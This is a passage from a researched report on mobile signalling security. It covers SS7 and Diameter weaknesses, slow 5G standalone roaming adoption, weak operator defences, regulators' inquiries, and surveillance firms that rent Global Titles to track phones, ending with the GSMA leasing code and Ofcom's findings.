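Roaming lags further behind, because both operators need a standalone network and a working connection between their gateways. In September 2026, T-Mobile US and the Indian operator Jio announced what they called the world's first standalone 5G roaming connection. A mediation platform run by Syniverse, a company that connects operators, made it possible, according to the companies' announcement in Odisha Diary's *T-Mobile and Jio Achieve World’s First 5G Standalone Roaming* (2026). The partners gave no further technical details, as Telecompaper's *T-Mobile, Jio claim world-first 5G SA roaming link* noted, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the signalling Syniverse can read.

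The claim to be first is also open to question, since the Swiss-based intermediary Comfone has described its own standalone roaming service as live after trials with two Asian operators. Either way, such services are still new. Drei Austria and the Finnish operator Elisa have agreed to open what they expect to be Europe's first commercial connection of this kind, according to Telecompaper's *Drei Austria partners Elisa to set up commercial 5G Standalone roaming connection*, and it too relies on a carrier, BICS. In autumn 2026 another carrier, Telenor Linx, was only just choosing a supplier for its gateway, according to Telecompaper's *Telenor Linx picks Titan.ium to support secure 5G SA roaming*.

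By contrast, more than 200 operators offered roaming on non-standalone 5G in March 2026, according to Kaleido Intelligence's market study *5G Roaming*. Over 80% of the operators in its survey said they needed to test new roaming functions, including the SEPP, immediately or in the near term. A traveller whose phone shows a 5G symbol is probably still relying on Diameter for signalling.

### Why the old protocols stay

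Each new generation of mobile network has joined the earlier ones without replacing them. Guillaume Lavernhe, who manages security products at BICS, told the trade magazine VanillaPlus that the industry "hasn't replaced 2G interconnect" but had added 3G, 4G and then 5G. BICS sells security for such connections, but independent researchers describe a similar pattern. Rupprecht and colleagues observed that network standards tend to remain in use for decades, and that engineers can make changes that break compatibility only when they design a new generation. 3GPP could therefore require a gateway between standalone 5G networks but could not impose one on the SS7 networks already in service.

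Phones are part of the reason. CSRIC pointed out that a 5G phone must also work on 4G, so the network has to keep Diameter to serve it. Phones also register on older networks as a fallback, so a traveller's location can be available through both SS7 and Diameter, and protecting one does not protect the other. Retiring an old network in one country does not fully solve the problem either, because phones still support the old technology, as Rupprecht and colleagues noted of 2G.

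An operator also depends on other networks, because it can use the newest protocol only with partners that have adopted it too. Suppose the French operator builds a standalone 5G network with a SEPP, and its Brazilian partner has only 4G. The two still have to exchange signalling through Diameter, or the traveller has no service when she lands. If the partner has only 2G and 3G, they have to use SS7. SS7 also remains important for texts and emergency services, and even a complete 5G core keeps some older connections, including ones that handle texts.

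Running several generations of network at once also makes the defences harder to manage. An operator may have one firewall for SS7, another for Diameter and a SEPP for 5G, each covering only part of the activity involving a subscriber. ENISA warned in 2018 that operators would have to monitor all these connections as a whole, and the GSMA now has a guideline, FS.21, on comparing data from the different protocols. ENISA also expected attackers to exploit flaws in 5G sooner after their discovery, because 5G uses common internet technology for which attackers already have tools.

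An operator could stop using SS7 entirely, but its customers would then lose service abroad wherever the local networks had nothing newer. Visitors from those countries would lose service on its network, and the operator would lose the roaming fees they pay.

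## How many operators applied the fixes, and why others did not

No public register lists the operators that have protected their signalling. Outsiders have to rely on a few surveys, on companies that sell security tests, and on what carriers tell regulators about their own security. Much of this evidence is old, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the findings.

### What European operators reported in 2017

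The most detailed count comes from ENISA, which sent its 2017 questionnaire to operators through national regulators. The GSMA and other industry associations also publicised it. After nine months, 39 companies had replied, from some of the largest groups in the EU to local operators. They described their own defences, and those that took security seriously were probably more likely to reply, so the results may overstate how well the industry was protected.

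| Defence | Operators reporting it, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| Home routing of texts | 34 |
| Filtering of signalling messages | 28 |
| Regular monitoring of signalling | 27 |
| Security requirements for carriers | 15 |
| Active testing or auditing | 13 |
| Signalling firewall | 11 |
| Advanced analytics | 5 |

Operators can do some filtering with equipment they already own, which helps explain why far more reported filtering than reported having a firewall. About 76% monitored for Category 1 messages, which an operator can block by type alone, but only about 43% monitored for the harder Categories 2 and 3. ENISA gave a single figure for both, so it is unclear whether operators protected visitors (Category 2) less than their own customers abroad (Category 3). About 60% inspected Diameter traffic from other networks, some of them only partially.

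ENISA concluded that most operators had a minimum level of protection against SS7 abuse. It thought this would probably stop most attacks, but not complex or targeted ones such as espionage. In its view, the industry already had solutions and guidelines for SS7, and the remaining problem was getting operators to use them more widely.

### Figures from developing countries and from vendors

The situation was much worse in the developing countries that ITU surveyed for its 2019 report. Most of the regulators and operators who replied did not know about the recommended defences, and fewer than one in ten of those who did had put them in place. Because ITU combined regulators and operators, these results do not directly show what share of networks had the defences, but they suggest that many operators had not yet begun to weigh the costs against the benefits.

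ITU also reported that only about a quarter of the European operators in ENISA's survey had implemented any of the stronger defences it described. That matches only the survey's figure for signalling firewalls. Far more operators reported using home routing and filtering, which ITU mentioned separately, so ITU's summary makes European operators look less protected than they said they were.

Companies that test networks commercially have published more alarming results. In a 2016 study cited by ENISA, Positive Technologies tried out attacks on operators' networks and succeeded in 80% of its attempts to disrupt service, 77% of those to extract data and 67% of those at fraud. Two years later the company estimated that nine out of ten texts could be intercepted. EPIC's *Reply Comment* (2024), a submission to the FCC, cites this as "one 2018 estimate" and names Positive Technologies only in the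 footnotes.

The company has a commercial interest in showing that networks are weak, and its clients may not be typical of the industry. But its tests measured whether attacks got through, which the surveys could not. An operator may truthfully report that it filters signalling even if its filter lets most attacks through. The attacks' high success rates are therefore compatible with ENISA's finding that most operators filtered, and they are a reason not to assume that an installed defence works.

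Newer figures are scarce. ENISA recommended in 2018 that it and national authorities analyse the situation periodically, but no comparable public survey seems to have followed. The counts from 2025 and 2026 mainly concern 5G. Analysys Mason's total of 85 standalone networks, for example, sets an upper limit on how many operators could be using the new gateway for roaming, but it doesn't measure their use of SS7 filters. The CISA study that EPIC published in November 2026 doesn't fill the gap either, because the experts finished it in 2022. EPIC says that intruders are still exploiting the weaknesses the study describes, but that doesn't show how many operators have defences.

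### Advice to American carriers

In the United States, the FCC first turned to CSRIC, its industry advisory council. A working group of twenty people wrote CSRIC's *Legacy Systems Risk Reductions* (2017). Five were federal officials, including Kevin Briggs, who later contradicted the carriers' account of the problem. Most of the others came from carriers and their suppliers, and the lead editor was the CTIA executive who also edited the 2018 report on Diameter. The group consulted outside specialists, including Karsten Nohl.

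The group advised operators to monitor and filter signalling in line with the GSMA's guidelines, share information about threats, and involve the intermediaries that relay messages, since they see traffic from many networks. It also advised them to assess their defences periodically, using their own staff or an outside firm. It wanted the industry to encourage customers to use encrypted calling and messaging apps. Much of this looked achievable. The experts thought most known threats relied on ten kinds of message, which operators could reject with four defensive measures, although attackers would probably adapt.

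The group addressed nearly all of its advice to the industry. Its only recommendation to the FCC was to consider asking CSRIC for further studies. In 2018 CSRIC gave similar advice on Diameter and asked the government to share threat intelligence, declassify it faster, and discuss extra protection for important officials. It also judged that many American networks had taken significant steps to keep out intruders, while many foreign networks had not.

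The FCC encouraged carriers to follow the SS7 advice in August 2017, and in April 2018 it asked them about their progress. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Requests Comment on Implementation of Measures* (2024), AT&T said it had installed new firewalls, adopted home routing and tested its network. T-Mobile reported a firewall specifically for SS7, and Verizon reported a firewall and test attacks on its own network. Sprint, since absorbed by T-Mobile, described monitoring and filtering. The same companies gave similar assurances about Diameter in 2020, and that July the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, announced that the industry had widely adopted CSRIC's recommendations.

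That conclusion rested largely on what the biggest carriers said about themselves. As the FCC reviewed the SS7 replies in 2018, David Simpson, a former head of its public safety bureau, told Inside Cybersecurity that there was "no clue as to whether the voluntary approach is even making a dent". The FCC could have tested the carriers' answers by asking for audit results, but it did not raise the idea until 2024.

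### The FCC's inquiry of 2024

In March 2024, a month after Wyden's letter to President Biden, the FCC opened a new inquiry focused on location tracking. It asked whether anyone had successfully tracked users of American networks through SS7 or Diameter since 2018, including through a rented American Global Title, and requested the date, method and perpetrator of each incident. It also asked carriers which recommendations they had followed, what had stopped them from following others, and how they guarded against abuse by roaming partners.

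The FCC also asked whether smaller carriers had taken precautions and, if not, why. It asked whether carriers were paying outside firms to audit their signalling defences, and whether they should have to send the results to the government. The FCC asked these questions in a public request for comment, so carriers could decline to answer.

Verizon reported no successful tracking since 2018 and, according to EPIC, told the FCC that it had supplied confidential information in October 2022. AT&T said it had confidentially described known threats and its plans to address them. The FCC may therefore know more than is public. CTIA said that CSRIC's safeguards were in place wherever carriers still used SS7 or Diameter, and that neither protocol carried many texts on American networks.

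The carriers also opposed compulsory audits. T-Mobile told the FCC that providers should not have to disclose the results of security audits, or even how often they did them. CTIA argued that a new requirement would complicate an "existing patchwork" of rules and undercut the Biden administration's effort to harmonise them. Duplicate audits would cost money, but a carrier that already commissions audits could give the FCC a copy at little expense. The need for secrecy was not a strong objection either, because the FCC allowed companies to file sensitive material confidentially.

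EPIC made roughly this argument in its reply of 28 May. It told the FCC to demand any existing audits, begin its own investigations and require carriers to report on their defences. EPIC argued that the FCC already had the power to do this, because the law forbids unreasonable practices by carriers and requires them to protect customers' data. If the FCC disagreed, EPIC wanted it to explain why and ask Congress for the missing powers.

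EPIC also noticed that the carriers' filings differed from one another and from Briggs's account. Verizon and T-Mobile said they knew of no incidents, while AT&T referred to known threats, although a company can know of a threat without having been successfully attacked. The EFF also called for audits of the major carriers. It was concerned about surveillance companies that exploit signalling for foreign governments, according to Communications Daily's *EFF Raises SS7 and Diameter Concerns at FCC* (2024).

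The inquiry did not lead quickly to a rule. In October 2024, EPIC's *Letter to FCC Enforcement Bureau and Privacy and Data Protection Task Force* (2024) was still urging the FCC to investigate SS7 and Diameter. The FCC adopted security safeguards for carriers after the Salt Typhoon break-ins but later rolled them back, according to DiMolfetta's *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (2026). In September 2026, senators from both parties proposed a voluntary replacement made up of best practices and independent certification. Certification would still improve on the carriers' own assurances if the certifiers were strict and the results were public.

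### Why an operator might not pay

About three-quarters of the operators in ENISA's survey said cost and complexity were keeping them from installing advanced protection. Some had equipment too old to support even basic measures. Most had only a few signalling specialists, who often worked apart from the security and fraud teams. A third of the operators also mentioned legal constraints. To recognise suspicious patterns, an operator may have to store parts of its signalling messages, which some regulators might treat as a breach of privacy, though another regulator might fault the same operator for failing to protect its customers.

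ITU gave another reason, which was that no regulation required the defences. This is plausible, although ENISA did not list it among the obstacles that operators named. An operator that had to install a defence would find the money. Otherwise, it has to justify the expense commercially, which is difficult when much of the benefit goes to other companies' customers.

The French traveller's safety in Brazil depends partly on filters that the Brazilian operator pays for, but she is not its customer. If someone tracks her through the Brazilian network, she may blame her French operator, or more likely never find out. The mismatch is even clearer when operators screen outgoing traffic. ENISA noted that an operator could use a firewall to check the messages leaving its network, which is particularly important if it rents Global Titles to other companies. This protects people on other networks,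 but the operator pays for it and may lose rental income.

Operators did more where their own income was at stake. Texts still brought in a lot of revenue in 2017, and ENISA found that attackers had new ways of sending them in bulk without paying. More than 80% of operators monitored for unusual text traffic, and 34 of the 39 used home routing. Revenue is probably not the only reason, since home routing is also relatively simple and does not require a partner's cooperation. But the pattern is consistent with operators being quicker to protect themselves from fraud than to protect customers from spying.

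The harm from wrongly blocking traffic is also easier for an operator to see than the harm from not filtering. If an operator blocks a foreign partner by mistake, travellers lose service, the partner complains, and both companies lose roaming revenue. If it lets through a query from a surveillance company, usually nothing appears to happen. CSRIC urged carriers to block cautiously because the overwhelming majority of SS7 traffic was legitimate. The advice was sensible, but it gives network managers a respectable reason to put off the stricter filters indefinitely.

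The lack of visible harm also makes it harder to get a budget for security. In ENISA's survey, 29 of the 39 operators reported fewer than ten attacks a year, including five that reported none. An operator that looks less carefully will find fewer attacks, so it may conclude from its own records that it doesn't need better monitoring. CSRIC wrote in 2017 that, without evidence of real abuse, managers saw the threats as "theoretical and academic" and security staff could not justify the spending. It suggested that operators share incident reports through a third party that would protect them from punishment.

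Customers cannot push operators to apply the fixes, because they have no way to tell a well-defended network from a poorly defended one. Regulators often know little more. ENISA received few or no reports of signalling incidents in the years before its study, partly because many national laws required operators to report only service interruptions. An operator therefore gains little reputation by spending on defences and risks little by going without them.

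### An illustration with 1,000 operators

Another problem with cryptographic protection is that both ends must adopt it. As an invented example, suppose the world has 1,000 operators, any two of which may need to exchange signalling, and 300 of them adopt the protection. The 1,000 operators form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), while the 300 adopters form 44,850 (300 × 299 ÷ 2). Thirty per cent of the operators have paid for the protection, but it covers only about 9% of the pairs.

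Each adopter knows that the other 299 protect their messages, so it can reject an unprotected message that claims to come from one of them. But it still has to accept unprotected messages from the remaining 700, so an attacker can pose as one of those instead.

Coverage grows slowly at first and then quickly. If 500 operators adopted the protection, it would cover about 25% of pairs of operators, and if 900 did, about 81%. Each new adopter also makes the protection more useful to earlier adopters, who do not share the new adopter's costs. An operator therefore has good reason to let others go first. If they all wait, the protection may never spread, even if every one of them would be better off with universal adoption.

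A good filter at the edge of an operator's own network improves that operator's protection at once, whatever other operators do. This helps explain why the industry focused on filtering after the cryptographic standards failed to spread. But the need for coordination cannot explain why 11 of the 39 operators ENISA surveyed reported no filtering, or why 28 had no signalling firewall. Cost, the risk of blocking legitimate traffic and the lack of outside scrutiny better explain those gaps.

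The illustration treats every pair of operators as equally important, which they are not. If the 300 adopters were neighbours whose customers often visited one another, they would protect far more than 9% of the traffic that mattered to them. CSRIC's proposed "circle of trust" relied on this. Operators in one region would connect directly and securely, and obtain their credentials from a common authority, which would also publish a list of compromised equipment. They would trust messages from inside the circle and examine the rest more closely. CSRIC considered a worldwide circle unrealistic and preferred to start small, perhaps with the United States and selected partners.

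Even a regional circle needs its members to agree, and CSRIC noted in 2018 that every operator in North America would have to agree. A government could require operators to take part, or only to install filters, as Britain has since done by giving its operators legal duties. ENISA suggested minimum requirements for the whole EU because it reasoned that the defences would benefit the region only if operators adopted them widely. Such rules protect people at home even when other countries do nothing, but they do much less for people travelling abroad.

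## Who has used the flaw, and against whom

Defences vary between networks, and one poorly guarded network may be enough to locate a phone. Government spies have exploited this, and so have companies that sell phone tracking, mostly to governments that lack the skills to do it themselves.

### Companies that sell phone tracking

First Wap, a Jakarta company, began in 1999 as a mobile messaging business. It turned to tracking after a law enforcement agency asked for help with counterterrorism, according to Risky Business' *small beer surveillance firms escape crackdown for now*. Its founder, the former Siemens engineer Josef Fuchs, had realised that SS7 could be used to locate phones. The company's product, Altamides, let a customer enter a number and see the phone's location within seconds, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Surveillance Secrets*, a 2025 investigation with media partners.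 Fuchs changed direction in the early 2000s, so First Wap was probably selling tracking that used the flaw years before Engel publicly demonstrated it.

Other vendors followed, and Miller and Lange list Circles, Cognyte, Rayzone, Defentek, Fink Telecom Services and the Italian firms RCS Lab and Tykelab among those that earlier reporting had exposed. They think only a fairly small number of organisations can track phones this way on a large scale, because it takes specialist engineers and access to private networks. Customers like the method because it doesn't require hacking the target's phone and generally leaves nothing on the phone for an investigator to find.

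Governments are the main buyers at the expensive end of the market. Sellers on the dark web offer cheap, basic tracking to anyone who pays in bitcoin, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The rapid rise of phone surveillance firms* (2020). The larger vendors usually say they supply only government agencies, for use against terrorists and serious criminals.

### How they get onto the network

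The simplest way to get access is to rent a Global Title from an operator. Rayzone, an Israeli company, rented one from Sure Guernsey, an operator in the Channel Islands, for three months from January 2018. It paid $13,000 a month through a subsidiary in the British Virgin Islands, according to invoices that reporters saw for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Spy companies using Channel Islands to track phones around the world* (2020), a joint project with the *Guardian*.

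Jersey and Guernsey use Britain's +44 country code but make their own telecoms laws. Foreign operators generally trusted the islands' signalling because it looked British, but British officials had almost no power over the companies sending it. Security analysts told the Bureau that for two years +44 had had more sources of malicious signalling than any other country code, and the islands probably accounted for most of them. An industry executive said that someone seeking access would probably get it on a small island.

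A network that leases an address can also sublet it. NewCore Wireless, a small operator in Minnesota, leased an address to another American network, which sublet it to a "wholesale partner". NewCore's head, Albert Kangas, learned from reporters that someone had apparently used the address in a surveillance operation. He said the connection had ended a month after the operation because of suspicious activity.

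Andreas Fink, a Swiss telecoms entrepreneur, collected access to phone networks in several ways from a terraced house in Basel. *Ghost in the network* (Lighthouse Reports, 2023) used leaked documents and confidential industry sources to connect more than 100 Global Titles to him. It also reported that he had offered a phone company employee $1,000 a month for access to a West African network, to "track suspects" in Mali. The operator POST Luxembourg had seen similar activity from the receiving end. De Oliveira (2023), a specialist there, counted more than 50 entry points in seven countries that Fink's company had used since late 2022, in a talk for ENISA titled *Threat actors targeting telecom companies*. The company had also registered as an operator in Switzerland and Sweden.

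Whichever way a tracking company gets in, its queries appear to come from a real operator. The French operator in the earlier example might receive a query that appeared to come from Guernsey and asked roughly what a Guernsey network would ask if the French traveller were visiting. The sender may also forge the address of an operator that has no deal with it. The address on a suspicious query is therefore weak evidence of who sent it. The operator it belongs to may have knowingly rented it to a tracking company, rented it out carelessly, or had it forged.

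### Whose phones they tracked

The best evidence about victims comes from an archive of First Wap's tracking operations that a Lighthouse reporter found on the deep web. It holds 1.5 million records covering more than 14,000 phone numbers and people in over 160 countries. Unlike most data on signalling abuse, it includes what the software's users saw, so it is evidence of successful tracking as well as attempts. The records identify people only by phone number, and journalists spent months working out whose numbers they were.

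The people tracked included politicians and business leaders, but also a teacher, a therapist and a tattoo artist. Anne Wojcicki, the founder of the DNA-testing company 23andMe, appeared in the tracking data more than a thousand times as she moved around Silicon Valley. In Italy, someone tracked the journalist Gianluigi Nuzzi days after he published an exposé of corruption in the Vatican, while police were closing in on his source. In South Africa, users of the software tracked associates of Patrick Karegeya, a Rwandan opposition leader, before his assassination in a Johannesburg hotel. A stalker tracked one woman for ten months, including during a holiday in Goa in 2012.

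Cases like the stalker's contradict the industry's claim that only government agencies use such tools. Confidential documents also showed that KCS Group, a British corporate investigations firm, had used Altamides to look for damaging information about its clients' opponents. KCS denied selling or using "inappropriate surveillance materials". Most of the archive dates from 2007 to 2014, so it is weak evidence of how many private customers the industry has now.

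Lighthouse therefore sent two undercover reporters to a surveillance trade fair in Prague in June 2025. They posed as intermediaries for clients including a mining company whose sanctioned owner wanted to monitor environmental protesters. First Wap's sales director, Günther Rudolph, said he could go to prison for arranging such a deal, but that the company could route it through Jakarta. First Wap later said there had been misunderstandings and that Rudolph had been talking only about technical feasibility. It denied any illegal activity, and said it vetted government clients and did no tracking itself. A senior salesman was willing to discuss the sale, but First Wap never had to decide whether to complete it.

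The evidence on Rayzone covers a later period but reveals less about individuals. In a sample of data from August 2019 to April 2020, the Bureau found that the company had enabled the targeting of more than 60 countries, with thousands of messages sent into over 130 networks. Spain was among the most targeted countries. The data did not show how many phones were involved, what the customers wanted or whether the attempts worked.

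The Bureau also connected Rayzone's rented Guernsey address to the hunt for Princess Latifa, a daughter of the ruler of Dubai. She fled the United Arab Emirates by yacht in 2018 and was recaptured off India. The day before commandos boarded, someone sent location queries for an American phone belonging to the skipper, Hervé Jaubert, through networks in six countries and territories. Two industry sources confirmed that Rayzone was renting the Guernsey address at the time. Jaubert said he did not have the phone with him, and firewalls blocked some of the queries, so there is no proof that SS7 helped anyone find the yacht. Rayzone denied any role and said that only its customers operate its tracking tools. Sure said it did not knowingly lease access for tracking.

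Gunmen shot dead Fredid Román, a journalist in the Mexican state of Guerrero, the day after someone tried to extract data from his phone, including its location. Lighthouse traced the attempt to a Global Title that Fink had leased, although Fink said he was not using it then. The timing gives investigators good reason to ask who ordered the query, but it does not show that the query succeeded or that the killers knew about it.

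Fink demonstrated his system to intelligence officials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by locating a person who, they said, ran an anonymous Facebook account critical of the government. In Israel and South East Asia, intruders used his systems to divert login codes and take over Telegram and other accounts.

He also had a legitimate business that handled such codes. Commsrisk, a trade publication, reported that a whistleblower had given Bloomberg and Lighthouse data on about a million login-code messages that passed through Fink's company in June 2023, the month after the Lighthouse investigation appeared. Large technology companies were thus, through subcontractors, entrusting security messages to a firm that journalists had just exposed, though this doesn't mean that anyone there read the codes. According to Priezkalns, Commsrisk's editor, Meta later told its partners not to use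 Fink for its messages, while Google, which had sent twice as many that way, had said nothing.

### Two campaigns that Citizen Lab traced

In April 2026, Miller and Lange described two further campaigns, using records from companies that run signalling firewalls and relay traffic between operators. The first came to light in November 2024, when someone spent about four hours trying to locate a well-known company executive, a customer whom a Middle Eastern operator described as a "VVIP". The queries used the names of eleven operators in nine countries. In older records, the researchers found more than 500 attempts with the same characteristics since November 2022, against people in Europe, Asia and Africa as well as the Middle East.

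The second campaign was much larger, with more than 15,700 attempts to locate phones since October 2022. In the February 2025 attack that the researchers examined most closely, the sender combined network queries with a hidden text message meant to make the target's SIM card report its position. A firewall blocked the message. All these totals count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. The totals come mainly from networks that had a firewall to record the attempts, so they could miss the least protected victims.

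Miller and Lange did not name the actor behind either campaign, but they thought the evidence pointed to commercial platforms serving state intelligence agencies. For the second campaign, they reported "clear links" to Fink's company, including tracking on the same days and similar patterns in the network names used. They also acknowledged that someone could have forged those names. Their caution is reasonable, since forged names can hide a surveillance company but could also falsely implicate one.

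The researchers were more specific about the networks the queries had passed through: 019Mobile in Israel, Tango Networks in Britain, and Airtel Jersey, now part of Sure. They stressed that an operator's address in the traffic did not imply that the operator took part, and did not believe 019Mobile had carried out the attacks. 019Mobile denied that anyone had used its systems in this way, according to Commsrisk's *Investigation Shows Telcos in Israel, UK and Jersey Enable Spying on Phones*. Its head of security added that "no risk to our customers has been identified", but the targets were customers of other operators. The researchers said 019Mobile's reply did not change their conclusions. Sure replied only after publication, and Tango had not responded by then.

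Earlier abuse had continued after it was made public. In 2023 Citizen Lab identified a Swedish Global Title, allocated to the company Telenabler, as a frequent source of tracking. Between October 2023 and April 2025 the researchers recorded more than 1,700 further attacks from the same address. Schneier on Security's *First Wap* (2025) reports that Telecom Liechtenstein did suspend its dealings with First Wap, which had sent hundreds of thousands of tracking queries through its network. By then the archive was public, and most of the victims' records in it were more than ten years old.

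### Tracking inside the United States

Kevin Briggs, the CISA specialist who contradicted the carriers in 2024, remains the most important witness on tracking inside the United States. Some of the incidents he described to the FCC happened as recently as 2022. EPIC's *Preventing Location Tracking via Diameter and SS7* (2024) also interprets his statement to mean that foreign companies had obtained the use of American Global Titles. Whether they had was one of the FCC's main questions.

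Briggs had access to government reporting and risked his position by speaking, which counts in his favour. But he gave few details and said he was leaving much out, so no outsider can count the victims or test his sources. Other evidence makes his account easier to believe. The NewCore lease shows how an American address could end up with an unknown user, and the Bureau found particular activity against the United States in Rayzone's data for August 2019. EPIC also cited a 2020 TechCrunch article on Saudi spies who had used the flaw to track phones.

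### Intruders working for states

A state can break into an operator instead of renting access. According to The Hacker News, the American security company CrowdStrike has described a group it calls Liminal Panda, which has spied on telecoms networks since at least 2020 and used one hacked operator to reach others. The group collects subscriber records, information about calls, and texts. CrowdStrike linked it to China with low confidence. Digital Watch's *Hackers infiltrate Southeast Asian telecom networks* reports, citing research by Palo Alto Networks, that in a separate campaign from February to November 2024, intruders probably backed by a state entered operators' networks in South East Asia, most likely to track people's locations.

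On 11 November, Enea's *The Enemy Within* (2026) described a group that the company named SilentAir. *Hacked Asian Telcos Used to Intercept Taiwanese Calls and Texts* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the group took over equipment at operators in at least six Asian countries and used it against people in a dozen more countries and territories, mainly Taiwan. It targeted between a handful and several thousand subscribers in a month, then went quiet, sometimes for months. Some targets were senior politicians and officials.

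SilentAir was unusually interested in reading messages. Interception attempts made up 18.3% of the attacks Enea saw from it, compared with about 2% for a typical surveillance company. Some succeeded, and the group obtained login codes moments after it began diverting a target's texts. The Hacker News' *SilentAir Hijacks Asian Telecom Networks to Intercept SMS 2FA Codes* (2026) notes that Enea gave no similar evidence of intercepted calls and did not establish whether the group then broke into anyone's accounts.

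Enea was highly confident that a state was behind SilentAir, but had only low confidence in a link to China. It inferred the link from the focus on Taiwan, the absence of Chinese targets, and working hours and holidays that matched China's. These signs are suggestive, but another state could imitate them. Enea named none of the operators or victims, could not analyse the group's malware, and could not see whether the hacked operators' own customers were also targets. It also sells firewalls that detect such attacks. Still, its account of the break-ins describes real attacks that sender authentication would not stop.

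Enea's work on Liminal Panda, published at the same time, suggests that such access may be fairly common. The company had seen infections directly, or found strong indications of them, at five to ten operators. It thought the true number might be several dozen, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. It said both groups had suffered a setback and could return.

Salt Typhoon, the best-known Chinese operation against phone companies, is only partly an example of the flaw's use. The hackers broke into at least nine American telecoms and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump. A former official told Bloomberg, in an article republished by Insurance Journal, that the hackers used SS7 for early reconnaissance but not to get into the networks. A second former official agreed that they did not get in through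 SS7. Both spoke anonymously, so their account is hard to check.

### Did governments' own use delay a fix?

Governments have bought tracking that depends on the flaw. A law enforcement agency's request led First Wap into the business, Rayzone says it makes its products only for government authorities, and Fink showed his system to Congolese officials. In the United States, the FBI investigated who had paid for a spying tool made by the Israeli company NSO Group and found that the FBI itself had, according to a 2023 *New York Times* article. EPIC cited the article among reports on SS7 and other weaknesses in phone networks.

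None of these investigations found a document or witness showing that a government had blocked a repair to protect its own access. The reasons on record for inaction are more ordinary. Operators complained about the cost, and Briggs said CISA feared upsetting the phone companies. A British government source told the Bureau that SS7 was "toxic, horrendous" but that if you got the repair wrong you would "disconnect yourself from the rest of the world".

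Governments also have their own officials to protect, and some have acted. Britain has large intelligence agencies but still tightened its telecoms law, and Ofcom later cited the Rayzone findings when it banned leasing, as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism noted. Huawei and ZTE, both Chinese, were among the companies that contributed most to the 5G specifications, which contain the strongest signalling protection 3GPP has written. If Beijing wanted to preserve the flaw for its spies, it did not keep that protection out of the specifications.

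A more plausible effect is indirect. Government customers expect secrecy, and Rayzone cited the risk to its clients' operations when it declined to answer the Bureau's detailed questions. The less the public learned about real cases, the easier it was for phone company managers to treat the threat as theoretical, as CSRIC found they did in 2017. Officials who benefited from the flaw also had little reason to correct those managers. This last step is inference and would be difficult to prove, because officials rarely leave a record of choosing not to raise a problem.

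## Renting network addresses: from a voluntary code to a legal ban

Surveillance companies have often reached the signalling network by renting a network address, called a Global Title, from a legitimate operator. In response, the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, published a code of conduct in 2023 for operators that rent out these addresses. Two years later none of them had signed it, and Britain banned such rentals. This is the clearest test of self-regulation in the history of SS7, because a regulator with the power to demand answers from operators checked what they had done.

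### Who rents an address, and why

A company that leases a Global Title can exchange signalling messages with mobile networks around the world under an operator's address. It connects its own equipment to the international network through the operator or a carrier.

Ofcom lists many lawful reasons to rent network addresses, including bulk texting, connecting cars and meters, and testing operators' defences. Some virtual operators run their own customer databases and switching equipment, which need addresses to communicate with the network whose radio masts the operators use. Other companies put a second, hidden number on a traveller's SIM card so the phone can roam under a larger operator's agreements.

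Other companies look up information about phone numbers for businesses, such as whether a number is valid, which network it is on, or whether someone has recently moved it to a new SIM card, which can be a sign of fraud. Some of these services also report the user's location. These differ from tracking companies in purpose and permission, neither of which is visible in the signalling message.

A lease hides the sender because the messages carry only the operator's address. The receiving network has no contract with the company renting the address and would need help from the operator or a carrier to identify that company. If the company has sublet the address, even the operator may not know who is using it.

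Some leases let the company bypass the operator's network, so the operator cannot monitor the traffic sent under its name. As of 2025, Ofcom knew of no current leases of this kind, but security specialists had found them particularly worrying.

### The GSMA's code of conduct

The GSMA published its code, FS.52, in March 2023. The code strongly recommends that members not lease Global Titles and says alternatives exist for most uses. It sets out detailed duties for members that continue leasing.

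The code makes the operator answerable for everything its lessees send, including any legal liability. Before leasing an address, the operator must investigate the lessee and its proposed use, and it must repeat the check periodically. The lessee's traffic must pass through the operator's own network, where the operator must block any type of message that the declared use does not need. The operator must also name its lessees in the GSMA's roaming database, identify them to any network that produces evidence of abuse, and keep summary records for at least four months. The code discourages subletting but allows it. The operator must end the lease if a lessee has lied about subletting or about its purpose. Carriers also have duties, such as blocking leased traffic on request and helping to trace suspicious messages.

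These were serious requirements, since many lessees had previously had unrestricted access to SS7. The code left out some uses, including roaming on a second number. A revision in November 2024 made only small changes. It removed the transitional wording about ending leases that bypassed the operator's network, which had set a deadline of the end of 2023. It also allowed operators to lift their filters for a security test if the network being tested agreed.

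Enforcement was much weaker than the duties. According to the GSMA's *Eligibility* page, a GSMA member operator that leases out addresses can become a "signatory" by declaring that it complies, as can any carrier involved in leasing. Operators that do not lease can only be "supporters". A company may have an outside party verify its declaration, but the GSMA does not validate declarations itself, according to its notice *Inviting Declarations of Compliance and Support for GT Leasing Code of Conduct*. Members can complain about a listed company if they see suspicious traffic from it. The worst penalty the notice mentions is removal from the list.

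In May 2025 Stephen Ornadel, who had chaired 59 meetings of the GSMA's task force on leasing, wrote in a personal capacity that the GSMA's leasing code had no signatories and only a handful of supporters (Commsrisk, *UK Regulator Becomes International Evangelist on Global Title Leasing*). At the end of August 2026 the GSMA's *GT Leasing Code of Conduct* list still read "Awaiting signatory declarations". It named at least eleven supporters, up from seven in February 2025, all with unverified declarations. Four of the eleven belong to the Deutsche Telekom group.

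An empty list does not prove that every operator ignored the code. An operator that took the GSMA's main advice would stop leasing, and could then be only a supporter. An operator that kept leasing had little to gain by signing, since signing meant publicly admitting to a practice its own trade association advised against and accepting liability for its customers' traffic. Some operators may have followed parts of the code without saying so, which could be learned only by asking them.

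### What Ofcom found when it asked

In January 2023, Ofcom required every operator with +44 mobile numbers to say whether it let other companies use its Global Titles. Seven said they did, and a year later Ofcom sent them a longer set of questions. An eighth came forward in August 2024, a month after Ofcom published its proposals for a ban. Together the eight had 85 leasing arrangements with 75 companies. Four of these arrangements were with suppliers that worked solely for the operator. The four largest lessors accounted for about nine in ten of the other 81.

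Most of the eight had some safeguards, but these varied widely. One British operator made no checks on a company before leasing to it, and two had no process for suspending a lease after misuse. Ofcom asked seven of the operators about the GSMA's code, and none had implemented it in full. Four had not implemented it at all, two had implemented parts of it and one was in the process of doing so, although a footnote in the same document puts the number that had done nothing at three.

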